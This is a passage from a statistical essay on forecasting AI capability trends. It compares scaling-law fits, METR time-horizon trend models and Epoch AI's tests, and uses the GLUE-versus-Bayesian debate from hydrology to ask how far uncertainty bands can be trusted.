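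Their replacement treats training as a simplified optimisation problem whose average outcome they can calculate. Its inputs are model size, the number of updates and the batch size, which is the amount of data processed per update. The loss is a floor plus three terms that account for limited model size, unfinished training and the random noise in each update. The basic version of the formula has seven parameters. On their own models, which had up to 2 billion parameters, it predicted losses better than the Chinchilla formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

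Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, use a flexible formula that smoothly joins several power laws, so its slope can change at one or more breaks. It can also represent overfitting and badly chosen training settings. They fitted it and several rivals to part of each dataset and scored them on held-out points. They report that it extrapolated considerably more accurately than the rivals across a varied set of tasks.

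These tests use unseen data, so they are more persuasive than a closer fit to the past. But they compare only the best curve from each formula, so they don't show how many parameter sets of the new formula would pass the same cut-off. Extra parameters usually allow more sets to pass. For example, some formulas raise the whole sum of power laws to a further power g. With a single input this gives (K·C^−γ)^g, and the data can determine only the product of γ and g, not their separate values.

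Bayesian extrapolation is meant to include many curve shapes from the start. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, some have one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. They hid the later part of each curve and trained a neural network to predict it as a probability distribution. Given real data, the network immediately produces an uncertainty band without fitting a curve.

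Like GLUE, the method starts from a large random sample of curves, but its network then learns to weight them as a formal likelihood would, with no cut-off. Lee and colleagues report that it gave better point forecasts and uncertainty estimates than earlier methods in tests on real scaling data, especially when there were few observations.

If the visible part of a curve is falling, their program never puts a new break in the hidden part. They considered such breaks too hard to predict and found that allowing them led to excessive uncertainty and poor forecasts. This rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to pay for a larger training run, but it means the band gives almost no weight to a sudden change of slope after the data end. A reader would have to know the training recipe to discover that.

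### What a band for loss says about tasks

Capability forecasts are about task performance, so forecasters usually convert loss to accuracy with a logistic curve, which rises from chance to a ceiling as loss falls. The same uncertainty about loss can matter a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another, depending on where each task sits on that curve. Suppose accuracy on some task is 1/(1 + e^(10(L − M))), where M is the loss at which a model gets half the questions right. If M is 2.07, the two-floor forecasts of 2.04 and 2.10 mean accuracies of 57% and 43%. If M is 2.5, they mean 99% and 98%.

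Predicting task performance from loss adds further error. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested this step on 66 tasks. Even when given the true future loss, the logistic curves were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. Errors were around four times as large for models from unfamiliar families as for new runs of familiar models. A task forecast would therefore still have an uncertainty band even if the future loss were known exactly.

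Hu and colleagues cut the average error to 1.99 points with a neural network that takes as input the loss on each word-like unit of text and the model's past accuracy. The network also gives an uncertainty range, and its 80% range contained 77.6% of the results, which is good calibration. However, the network was given the first fifth of each training run and only had to predict the rest, a much shorter extrapolation than forecasting models that do not exist yet.

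There is some evidence that loss captures capability fairly completely among models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that such models have similar capabilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes and designs differ. The relationship breaks down when the data change. Developers change their data all the time, so a curve that links loss to performance for this year's models may not hold for next year's. METR also connects the recent speed-up in time horizons with reinforcement learning, which developers apply after the training that the loss formula describes.

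Forecasters can also predict performance without knowing a model's training loss. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. Three underlying measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. They used these measures to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from that of weaker models. This method works across model families, but forecasters still need to relate the measures to compute before giving a date.

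### Compute, data and efficiency as inputs

To turn any of these curves into a forecast over time, a forecaster must also forecast the inputs. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold a year, C in the two-floor example would take about six years to grow from 10⁴ to 10⁸.

Better algorithms shorten this time because they get the same result from less compute. Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Multiplying that by the growth in compute gives a 27-fold yearly increase in "effective" compute, which reduces the time to 2.8 years. The efficiency estimate therefore affects the date more than the choice between the two floors does.

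The multiplication assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but results from Ruan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Within each model family, they found that general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed widely. A tenfold increase in compute raised their main capability measure by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.13 for OPT, an older family from the same company. If newer methods make the slope steeper, their advantage grows with scale, and a single multiplier can't describe it.

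The compute figures are often outside estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models have typically been too high. If outsiders tend to err in the same direction, averaging more of their estimates will not remove this epistemic error.

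The harm from this error depends on whether it has changed over time. If every estimate is three times too high, the fitted amplitude compensates and the forecast is unaffected, provided the forecaster measures future compute on the same inflated scale. But if the estimates were right six years ago, when developers published more, and have gradually become three times too high, true growth of fourfold a year would look like 4.8-fold. The fitted exponent γ would then be about 12% too small.

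A forecaster using GLUE can draw a bias of this kind at random, apply it to the whole record and refit the curves, as with a shared error in METR's human completion times.

Errors in the compute estimate also cause errors in the efficiency estimate. If capability has grown as though effective compute rose 27-fold a year, then 4.8-fold growth in actual compute leaves 5.6-fold for better algorithms, and fourfold growth leaves 6.75-fold. The forecaster should draw one rate and calculate the other, because drawing them independently would produce many pairs that don't fit past growth. As long as both trends continue, the split doesn't affect the forecast. If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, reaching 10⁸ would take 5.3 years with 5.6-fold efficiency growth and 4.8 years with 6.75-fold. It could take much longer than either, because researchers need compute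 to discover better algorithms.

Data may run short before compute does. Training sets grew 50-fold in four years, from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, they would reach the high end of that interval a little over two years after the low end.

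Developers who run out of text can train a model on the same text several times, but the Chinchilla formula has no term for this repetition. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula that counts the tokens a model processes separately from the distinct tokens available, and adds a term for overfitting, in which the model learns the peculiarities of a limited dataset. In the Chinchilla runs the two counts were about the same, so changes in the other terms can offset a change in the overfitting term, and the data determine it only weakly. When the formula is fitted to those runs, the overfitting term makes up 64% of the combined size of the three terms at the centre of the grid. A forecaster who expects a shortage of text needs training runs that repeat their data to different degrees.

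## Capability trends over time: how many curves fit

A forecaster can extrapolate a measure of capability directly over time instead of predicting compute, data and algorithms separately. The record is short, and two analyses from 2026 seem to disagree about how much it reveals. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, finds that four curves perform almost equally well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that a single straight line predicts worse than other curves on three of four capability measures. Much of the disagreement arises because the two analyses used their curves to predict different things.

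### Four curves through METR's task results

METR estimates each system's time horizon first and then draws a trend through the horizons as if they were exact. Moss estimated both together from the results on individual tasks, with the same kind of formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to single tasks instead of benchmarks. Moss assumed that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, but let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

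Ability follows a trend over release dates, with a random deviation for each system, since systems released on the same day can differ in ability. Moss tried four trends. Because ability is tied to the logarithm of human time, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

| Trend in ability | Adjustable numbers | Mean date of a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Mean date of a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
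|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The newest system in the fit was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year one takes about ten and a half doublings. The linear fit covers them in 46 months, or 4.4 months per doubling, and the quadratic fit in 25 months, or an average of 2.4 months per doubling. The gap between their mean dates therefore grows from ten months at the one-month threshold to 31 months at the 125-year threshold. Moss acknowledges that all the uncertainty intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as known.

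Moss compared the fits with a leave-one-out score, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model would give each observation if it were fitted only to the others. The best and worst of the four trends differed by at most about 6 points.

If we read the score as a log-likelihood, a difference of 6 points would mean odds of about 400 to one. But the score is an estimate, so statisticians compare a difference with its standard error. In a worked example about the energy content of milk, *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* gives the worst of four models a score 4.7 points below the best, with a standard error of 2.5. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it is weak grounds for rejecting even the worst model.

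Using this score to compare trends has a more basic problem. Leave-one-out scores usually hide one result at a time, such as one system's attempts at one task. METR has more than 200 tasks, so the system's results on the others still show how able it is, and Moss's model lets each system depart from the trend. The trend therefore has little influence on the prediction, and even trends with very different shapes should score alike. If the score worked this way, it shows only that the four trends do equally well at predicting another result for a system already tested, which leaves open whether they are equally good at predicting the next system.

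The exchange that followed supports this suspicion. Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that the line and a power law that accelerates only slightly would fit the whole period best. Moss then merged the current dataset with the older one, which METR describes as covering models from 2019 to November 2025, and refitted all four trends. The largest difference in score fell to about 3 points, even though the plot now had a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth trend followed well. Since the kink hardly affected the score, the score is not a very strict test of the trend.

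Moss still thought leaving out the older data was probably better, because the kink comes roughly where the current dataset begins. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it removes the part of the record most likely to help distinguish between the curves.

Moss did not try a two-piece line because he wanted to save computing time. A reader later fitted one, allowing for errors in the human times, and found a bend in early 2024. The reader compared it with the straight line by stacking, which *Deciding Between Competing Theories* describes as finding the best predictive mixture of models. The two-piece line got 64% of the weight, which the reader took as a slight preference because the two fits were almost equally good.

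The reanalysis also allowed the power law to grow slower than exponential, but the estimate was faster, so the data do not support growth that has been slowing all along. The saturating curve's good score is consistent with this, because an S-curve can speed up before it slows down, whereas a power law bends in only one direction. The data also cannot rule out a finite-time singularity, because the estimate of its date stayed at the prior.

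### Predicting the next six months

Epoch AI tested its curves more strictly. It fitted each one to the early part of a record, predicted the systems released over the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The later systems play no part in the fit, so a good prediction has to come from the trend.

The table lists the eight candidates, where y is the measure of capability and t is the time since the first observation.

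| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and a separate line for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two pieces with a break, whichever scores better after a penalty for extra parameters |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t), with c ≥ 0 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 |
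| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), with c > 0 |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Since the horizon is already in logs, "exponential" in the table means that its logarithm grows exponentially. The test windows began in January 2024 for METR's horizons and in June 2024 for the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over six months, a compromise between forecasting a meaningful distance ahead and working with a short record.

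The reasoning split did best on the first three measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which converts the same benchmark's results into the time humans would need for the tasks, also describes steady growth. Its horizons double about every five months, rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML may not show the speed-up because it allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the growth rate would be hard to detect.

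Epoch AI also identified curves that were nearly as good as the winner by removing part of the data and ranking the curves again. It removed one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the record where it had converted the data to daily values. A curve counted as nearly as good if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these altered records.

This rule does a similar job to GLUE's cut-off, but it measures how stable the ranking is, not how well a curve fits. A curve whose error is always 1% larger than the winner's never wins, so the rule excludes it, although a modeller using GLUE would find it just as acceptable. A more erratic curve can get in by winning after just one deletion, because a single win meets the 5% requirement in a record of 20 points or fewer. Like any rule based on distance from the best fit, this rule can't reject every curve. Epoch AI calls it approximate and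 does not present it as a formal test.

Even by this rule, several accelerating curves did well on each of the three measures, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Its results count against a constant pace since 2023, at least in programming and mathematics, but some equifinality remains because they don't show whether progress moved to a faster constant pace or is still speeding up.

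A six-month test could hardly settle that. In the five-point example, the highest quadratic that passed a cut-off of 0.25 doublings is 37 times the trend two years after the last measurement. At six months, the same curve is only 2.2 times the trend, a difference that is hard to detect because METR's confidence interval for a single system often extends by a factor of two in each direction.

The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI estimated its parameters without later data, but nobody in June 2024 could have included a separate line for reasoning models, because none existed yet. The comparison shows that the split fits past results well. A forecaster in 2024 would have needed a form that allowed for an unspecified break, as forecasters still do today for the next one.

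It is also unclear whether reasoning models caused the break. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to October 2024 on METR's horizons, but to April 2024 on its own Capabilities Index, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI notes that several related changes happened within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing while a system works on its answer.

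None of the eight curves levels off. Epoch AI restricted every smooth form to a constant or rising pace. The split and the piecewise line could slow down, but neither has a ceiling. These choices were sensible for a study of whether progress had accelerated, but they mean the result is not evidence against a plateau.

In a follow-up using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best reasoning models. It rises 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as in Moss's linear fit.

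The follow-up extends the line to about 170 points at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The interval accounts for errors in the scores and scatter around the line but, like each of Moss's intervals, not for uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

### Each point is an estimate

Both analyses depend on measurements that could have come out differently. Kwa (METR, 2026) thinks many people overstate the precision of time horizons. In March 2026, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, examined how much reasonable changes in method would change the estimates.

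Barry's note for METR identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. The suite has about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR accounts for this in its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks at random, and the intervals often span a factor of two either way. The shortage of tasks was worse in METR's original suite. *How to game the METR plot* points out that this suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range of horizons where frontier progress took place in 2025.

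The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the success curve, especially for systems near the top of the range. Barry tried about ten alternatives to METR's logistic curve, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower and raise the estimated horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

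| Treatment of the Claude Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The noise correction is the least certain of these. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses, used where no human time is available, fall within a factor of four. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Barry estimated this effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The resulting correction lowers frontier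 systems' horizons by around 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Most of these changes stay within METR's confidence intervals, but they are still a problem for anyone fitting a trend. They mostly lower the newest horizons and leave the older ones roughly where they were, which bends the curve, whereas lowering every horizon by 40% would not change the pace of growth.

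In the five-point example, lowering the final horizon by 40%, from 4 hours to 2 hours 24 minutes, cuts the best straight line's prediction for two years later from 64 hours to 31. The best quadratic now peaks at about three and a half hours and then declines. A forecaster using GLUE should therefore draw both an error shared by all the systems and one that grows towards the top of METR's range.

Forecasts based on 80% success are even more sensitive to method. Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the average success rate at a given length by more than easy tasks raise it. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already accounts for most of this effect, since METR fits it to all the tasks of each length together. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe only tasks of average difficulty, but still doubted that its method properly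 averages over hard and easy ones.

For one system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random. Barry's Bayesian model, which also averages over hard and easy tasks, gave recent systems horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's 5-minute estimate was so low because it mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose times researchers had guessed.

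This choice affects dates less than you might expect from these gaps, because it mostly moves the whole trend up or down. Switching from an average task to a random one delays Moss's 125-year date by 20 months on the linear trend and by 10 months on the quadratic.

The definition of the horizon can also favour one curve over another. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI systems with human reliability instead of a fixed 50% success rate. Horizons defined this way rise much more steeply and support faster-than-exponential growth more strongly.

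### Whether human time is a straight ruler

METR and Moss both assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *BRIDGE* (2026) supports this assumption. It estimates difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, finds the same linear relationship, and arrives at a doubling time of about six months. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's own tasks, so a straight line can summarize the whole range well and still be wrong over part of it.

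Their evidence for the bend comes from held-out data. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both flexible models beat the straight-line version on all 12. The gains came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and a few of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the flexible and straight-line versions give almost the same results.

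They also found that a system's repeated attempts at a task mostly end the same way. The attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of the sets, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

METR's method draws a straight line through the flat stretch, and its published horizons nearly match the rescaled ability scores, with an R² of 0.996. Any bend in METR's chart is therefore also present in the ability scores, so the flat stretch does not explain the speed-up of 2024, when leading systems were passing through that range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

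Another flat region, or a steep one, among tasks longer than 30 hours would change the forecast for a 125-year horizon under all of Moss's trends.

Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, found that groups of systems tend to beat or miss the predictions of METR's success curve on the same tasks. These non-random errors are another sign that the curve leaves something out, and one more reason not to count each system as an independent observation. Ududec replaced the curve with a model in which a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. This removed the pattern among systems, but a similar pattern among tasks remained.

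### Which curves to keep

Some curves fit so badly that they fail whichever score is used. If the horizon had grown by the same number of minutes every year from GPT-3 (2 seconds) to GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes), GPT-4's horizon would have been about 74 minutes, but METR estimated it at 4 minutes.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* notes that in METR's original paper, an exponential fitted far better than either a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola. A plain hyperbola, H = A/(s − t), can grow 4,000-fold only if the time left before the singularity, s − t, shrinks 4,000-fold. To pass through both GPT-3 and GPT-5, it would have to become infinite about half a day after GPT-5's release. A curve with a finite-time singularity and an adjustable exponent avoids this problem, so the plain hyperbola's failure does not rule out singularities in general.

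A forecaster also has good reason to drop an exponential with a constant growth rate since 2019. Moss's refit and Epoch AI's tests both point to a break or a bend, and the evidence from the Capabilities Index and the mathematics index does not depend on METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. WeirdML is a reason to keep the constant-rate curve for forecasts about tasks that developers have not trained models for. Curves in which growth slows throughout are also ruled out.

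Curves with low ceilings are harder to reject than they seem. The most pessimistic of titotal's six curves levels off at 10 hours. METR's standard estimate for Opus 4.6 is above that ceiling, while the estimate from private tasks alone is well below it. Later, stronger systems make a 10-hour ceiling less plausible, but the same difficulty will recur with any ceiling near the top of METR's range.

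The remaining curves include a straight line at the recent pace, a quadratic, a power law, a singularity with an adjustable date and exponent, and an S-curve with a ceiling above the record. Depending on the curve, a 125-year horizon arrives around 2030, a few years later, or never.

If a forecaster gives Moss's four trends equal total weight, a quarter of the weight goes to the saturating curve, which almost never reaches 125 years. A 90% band for the arrival date would then start around the beginning of 2029 and have no upper end. To get a finite upper end, the forecaster would have to give that curve less than about 5% of the weight. Neither comparison can justify a weight that low, because Epoch AI did not test a curve with a ceiling and Moss's score barely tests the trend.

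## Whether the band can be read as a probability

A 90% GLUE band summarizes the accepted curves. In the five-point example, one such band ran from 4.6 to 885 hours, which means that 90% of the accepted quadratics, drawn uniformly, forecast a horizon in that range. The real horizon does not necessarily have a 90% chance of falling there, because the band depends on the forecaster's decision to use quadratics and on the chosen parameter ranges, score and cut-off.

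GLUE's developers do not claim that the band can be read as a formal probability. *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* accepts that a method which tries to allow for epistemic error "cannot ensure a formal probabilistic interpretation". In *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al*, Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012) point out that, as Beven's manifesto acknowledges, the limits are not meant to contain the stated fraction of observations. They ask why anyone should then attach numbers to the band, and how anyone could verify them.

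### Coherence

Mantovan and Todini called GLUE incoherent in 2006. Bayesian inference is coherent in the sense that updating on a record in parts, such as the first half and then the second, gives the same result as updating on all of it at once.

*Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* gives an example in which an analyst compares two hypotheses about a series of attempts. The chance of success is either exactly 50% or unknown, with every value equally plausible. Five successes in a row favour the unknown chance by 5.33 to 1. If five failures follow, the ten results together favour 50% by 2.71 to 1. So for someone who had already seen the successes, the failures favoured 50% by 5.33 × 2.71, or about 14 to 1. Seen alone, they would have favoured the unknown chance by 5.33 to 1. A coherent method automatically accounts for how earlier results change the evidence from later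 ones.

Weights based on the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency depend on how the forecaster divides the record. When the forecaster scores the record as a whole, the weights of the two curves with efficiencies of 0.96 and 0.94 differ by 2%. If the forecaster instead divides it into 100 batches and multiplies the scores, the better curve gets about eight times as much weight as the other, assuming each curve has the same efficiency on every batch as on the whole record.

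Mantovan and Todini tested GLUE on the abc model, a toy catchment with three parameters. Of the rainfall, a fraction *a* soaks into the ground, a fraction *b* evaporates and the rest runs off. A fraction *c* of the stored groundwater flows out in each period. They knew how the errors in their hypothetical record arose and used that knowledge in the formal Bayesian method, but used an informal score for GLUE. *Predictive probability assessment in hydrological modelling using a formal Bayesian inferential approach* (Todini, Martina and Mantovan, 2007) summarises the result as showing that GLUE cannot extract information from observations efficiently.

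A new measurement can widen a coherent band. *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (2026) explains that surprising data can increase uncertainty even in a correct Bayesian calculation. For example, suppose a forecaster's belief about a success rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. A single failure raises the standard deviation to 11 points. However, the variance cannot rise when averaged over all the results the forecaster thinks possible. One surprising AI system may therefore properly widen a band, but it is a fault if the band stays wide after a long run of results that matched the forecast.

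### A test with a known answer

Stedinger and colleagues used a rainfall-runoff model so simple that calibrating it is a linear regression. Exact formulas exist for the uncertainty intervals of a linear regression, so the researchers could compare GLUE's intervals with the correct ones.

The five invented horizons allow the same kind of test. Suppose the true trend is a straight line in log terms, and every measurement misses it by an independent Gaussian error with a known standard deviation σ of 0.25 doublings. For n measurements at dates tᵢ centred on zero, the standard error of the fitted line at date t is

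σ√(1/n + t²/Σtᵢ²)

With the five original dates, Σtᵢ² is 2.5, so the standard error at t = 3 is 0.25 × √3.8, or 0.49 doublings. The exact 90% range for the line extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, or ±0.80 doublings. A new measurement at t = 3 would have its own error, which adds 1 under the square root and widens the range to ±0.90.

Now let GLUE keep every line whose mean squared miss exceeds the best line's by at most 0.25², with equal weights.

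| 90% range at t = 3, in doublings | 5 measurements | 1,000 measurements over the same two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, for the line | ±0.80 | ±0.07 |
| Exact, for a new measurement | ±0.90 | ±0.42 |
| GLUE with the fixed cut-off | ±0.88 | ±1.07 |
| GLUE with Gaussian likelihood weights | ±0.80 | ±0.07 |

With five measurements, GLUE's band looks about right, but only by luck, since a cut-off of 0.5 would have given ±1.76. With 1,000 measurements, the exact range for the line is less than a tenth as wide as it was with five, while GLUE's range is wider. Replacing the informal score with the correct likelihood corrects the band completely. Stedinger and colleagues also found, in their own case, that GLUE agrees with standard statistics once the modeller uses a statistically valid likelihood.

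They also object that most GLUE studies give an interval only for the model's average prediction, and there is no reason to expect that interval to contain the stated share of future observations. In the example with five measurements, even the exact 90% range for the line at the middle of the record would contain a new measurement only about half the time. With 1,000 measurements, the range would contain a new one about 4% of the time, because the line is then known almost exactly but a new measurement is just as noisy as before.

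Clark and colleagues report that GLUE underestimated the total uncertainty in every experiment that Alberto Montanari ran in 2005, often by a lot. They also note that virtually all GLUE studies build the band from the accepted parameter sets alone and leave out the remaining error. Todini and colleagues likewise object that many hydrologists report the spread of the model's forecasts, when a decision-maker needs the probability of the real river level given what the model forecasts.

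This omission matters less for a long-range AI forecast. At t = 3, the exact range for the line would contain a new measurement 86% of the time, because uncertainty about the line is much larger than the error in one measurement. A forecaster who wants to predict the best system's true horizon, rather than METR's next estimate of it, should leave out measurement error anyway. But the band should still include how much systems' true abilities vary around the trend.

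### What the informal score assumes

Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2011), in *Pursuing the method of multiple working hypotheses for hydrological modeling*, criticise GLUE as a way of testing models because it rejects them by "a subjectively defined threshold in a subjectively defined pseudo-likelihood function". They also object that most users make no attempt to separate errors in the data from errors in the model, so both end up as extra spread in the parameters. They prefer to change one component of a model at a time, with the rest fixed, and test each change against several kinds of data. Unlike a river model, a trend curve has hardly any components to test this way, although a forecaster can do something similar by modelling compute, algorithms and task performance separately.

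The following year they asked whether the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency makes fewer assumptions than the simplest Gaussian model. Both rank curves by the sum of squared misses, which treats every observation as equally reliable and gives no extra weight to a run of misses in the same direction. A GLUE user makes much the same assumptions as a Gaussian modeller but doesn't state them, whereas the Gaussian modeller writes them down and can test them against the misses.

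They say limits of acceptability are an improvement for this reason. A triangular weight, like a Gaussian curve, specifies how likely errors of different sizes are. In their view, GLUE has been moving towards ordinary Bayesian methods without the checks that go with them.

*Generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) using adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling* (Blasone, Vrugt and colleagues, 2008) attempts a compromise by setting the cut-off so that the band contains an appropriate share of the observations. Others can then check whether the cut-off achieves its purpose. But when the record is short, the share can take only a few values. With five measurements it can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, and with 15 each measurement counts for almost 7 percentage points. A band that contains the right share of past observations may still have the wrong width five years ahead, because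 that width depends on curvature that those observations barely constrain.

### The developers' reply

The first reply, in *Comment on "Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment"* (2007), was that the test had been unfair because Mantovan and Todini assumed exact knowledge of the errors for the Bayesian method and then ignored it when they applied GLUE. Given similar knowledge, GLUE produced equally coherent results. *Estimation and propagation of parametric uncertainty* offers some support. In its model of dissolved oxygen in a stream, GLUE and the Metropolis algorithm, a standard Bayesian sampling method, converged on the same parameter distributions when the data were idealised.

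GLUE's developers call formal Bayesian inference a special case of GLUE, for modellers willing to make very strong assumptions about the errors. Clark and colleagues call this a "strong and perplexing misrepresentation". The developers are right about the weights, since GLUE allows a formal likelihood. Their claim is weaker for the band, because a Bayesian forecast of an observation also includes the remaining error, which GLUE as usually practised leaves out.

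Their better argument is that nobody has the correct error model for a real river. Beven, Smith and Wood (2011) expect epistemic errors to produce misses whose patterns change over time, so a statistical likelihood would greatly overestimate the information in the record. The average behaviour of these errors may not stabilise within the record, and errors during the forecast may be unlike any in it.

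They therefore reject the demand for coherence at the level of single observations. A modeller can instead score the record in blocks, such as whole storms, and combine the block scores coherently. The choice of blocks then reflects the modeller's belief about how much information the data contain. In the example with efficiencies of 0.96 and 0.94, treating the record as 20 storms would give the better curve about 1.5 times the weight of the other, rather than 1.02 times or eight times.

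Clark and colleagues answer that epistemic error is no reason to abandon probability. A modeller can propose a description of the errors, test it against the misses and new data, and revise it if it fails. The description can allow errors to be correlated, vary in size or change over time. This works for errors that have already appeared. *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* points out that the record cannot contain evidence of future errors that are quite different from past ones.

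That is a good reason not to trust a formal probability, but it does not make GLUE's quantiles more trustworthy. Clark and colleagues doubt that GLUE can represent changing conditions at all, because the modeller fixes the weights after calibration and neglects the remaining errors. If all the accepted curves assume that the current pace continues, weighting them informally will not make the band allow for a change of pace.

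The two sides nearly agree on what would improve forecasts. Clark and colleagues say that the only hope of anticipating a genuine shift is to understand the processes and estimate future inputs well. GLUE's developers cite a review of groundwater forecasts in which success depended largely on how well modellers estimated future conditions at the edges of the system. The equivalent inputs for a capability forecast are AI developers' spending on chips, data and reinforcement learning.

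### The dispute applied to AI trends

Clark and colleagues advise testing the error model, but this is hard with a record as short as METR's. With 15 leading systems, for example, the correlation between each error and the one before has a standard error of about 1/√15, or 0.26. A true correlation of 0.4 would often look like chance, yet it would make the usual error bars far too narrow.

The shared tasks are a more serious problem for formal methods. In *Sequential Bayesian inference with correlated heavy-ion datasets*, Du (2026) uses artificial data with an adjustable correlation to show that analysts can bias their estimates if they use the result from one dataset as the starting point for the next and treat correlated datasets as independent.

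A forecaster who updates on each new batch of METR results could make the same mistake. Suppose each batch's estimate of the trend level has two independent errors. One is specific to the batch and has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The other has a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, and all the batches share it because they use the same tasks. The total error in one batch's estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings.

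| Batches combined | Error if treated as independent | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

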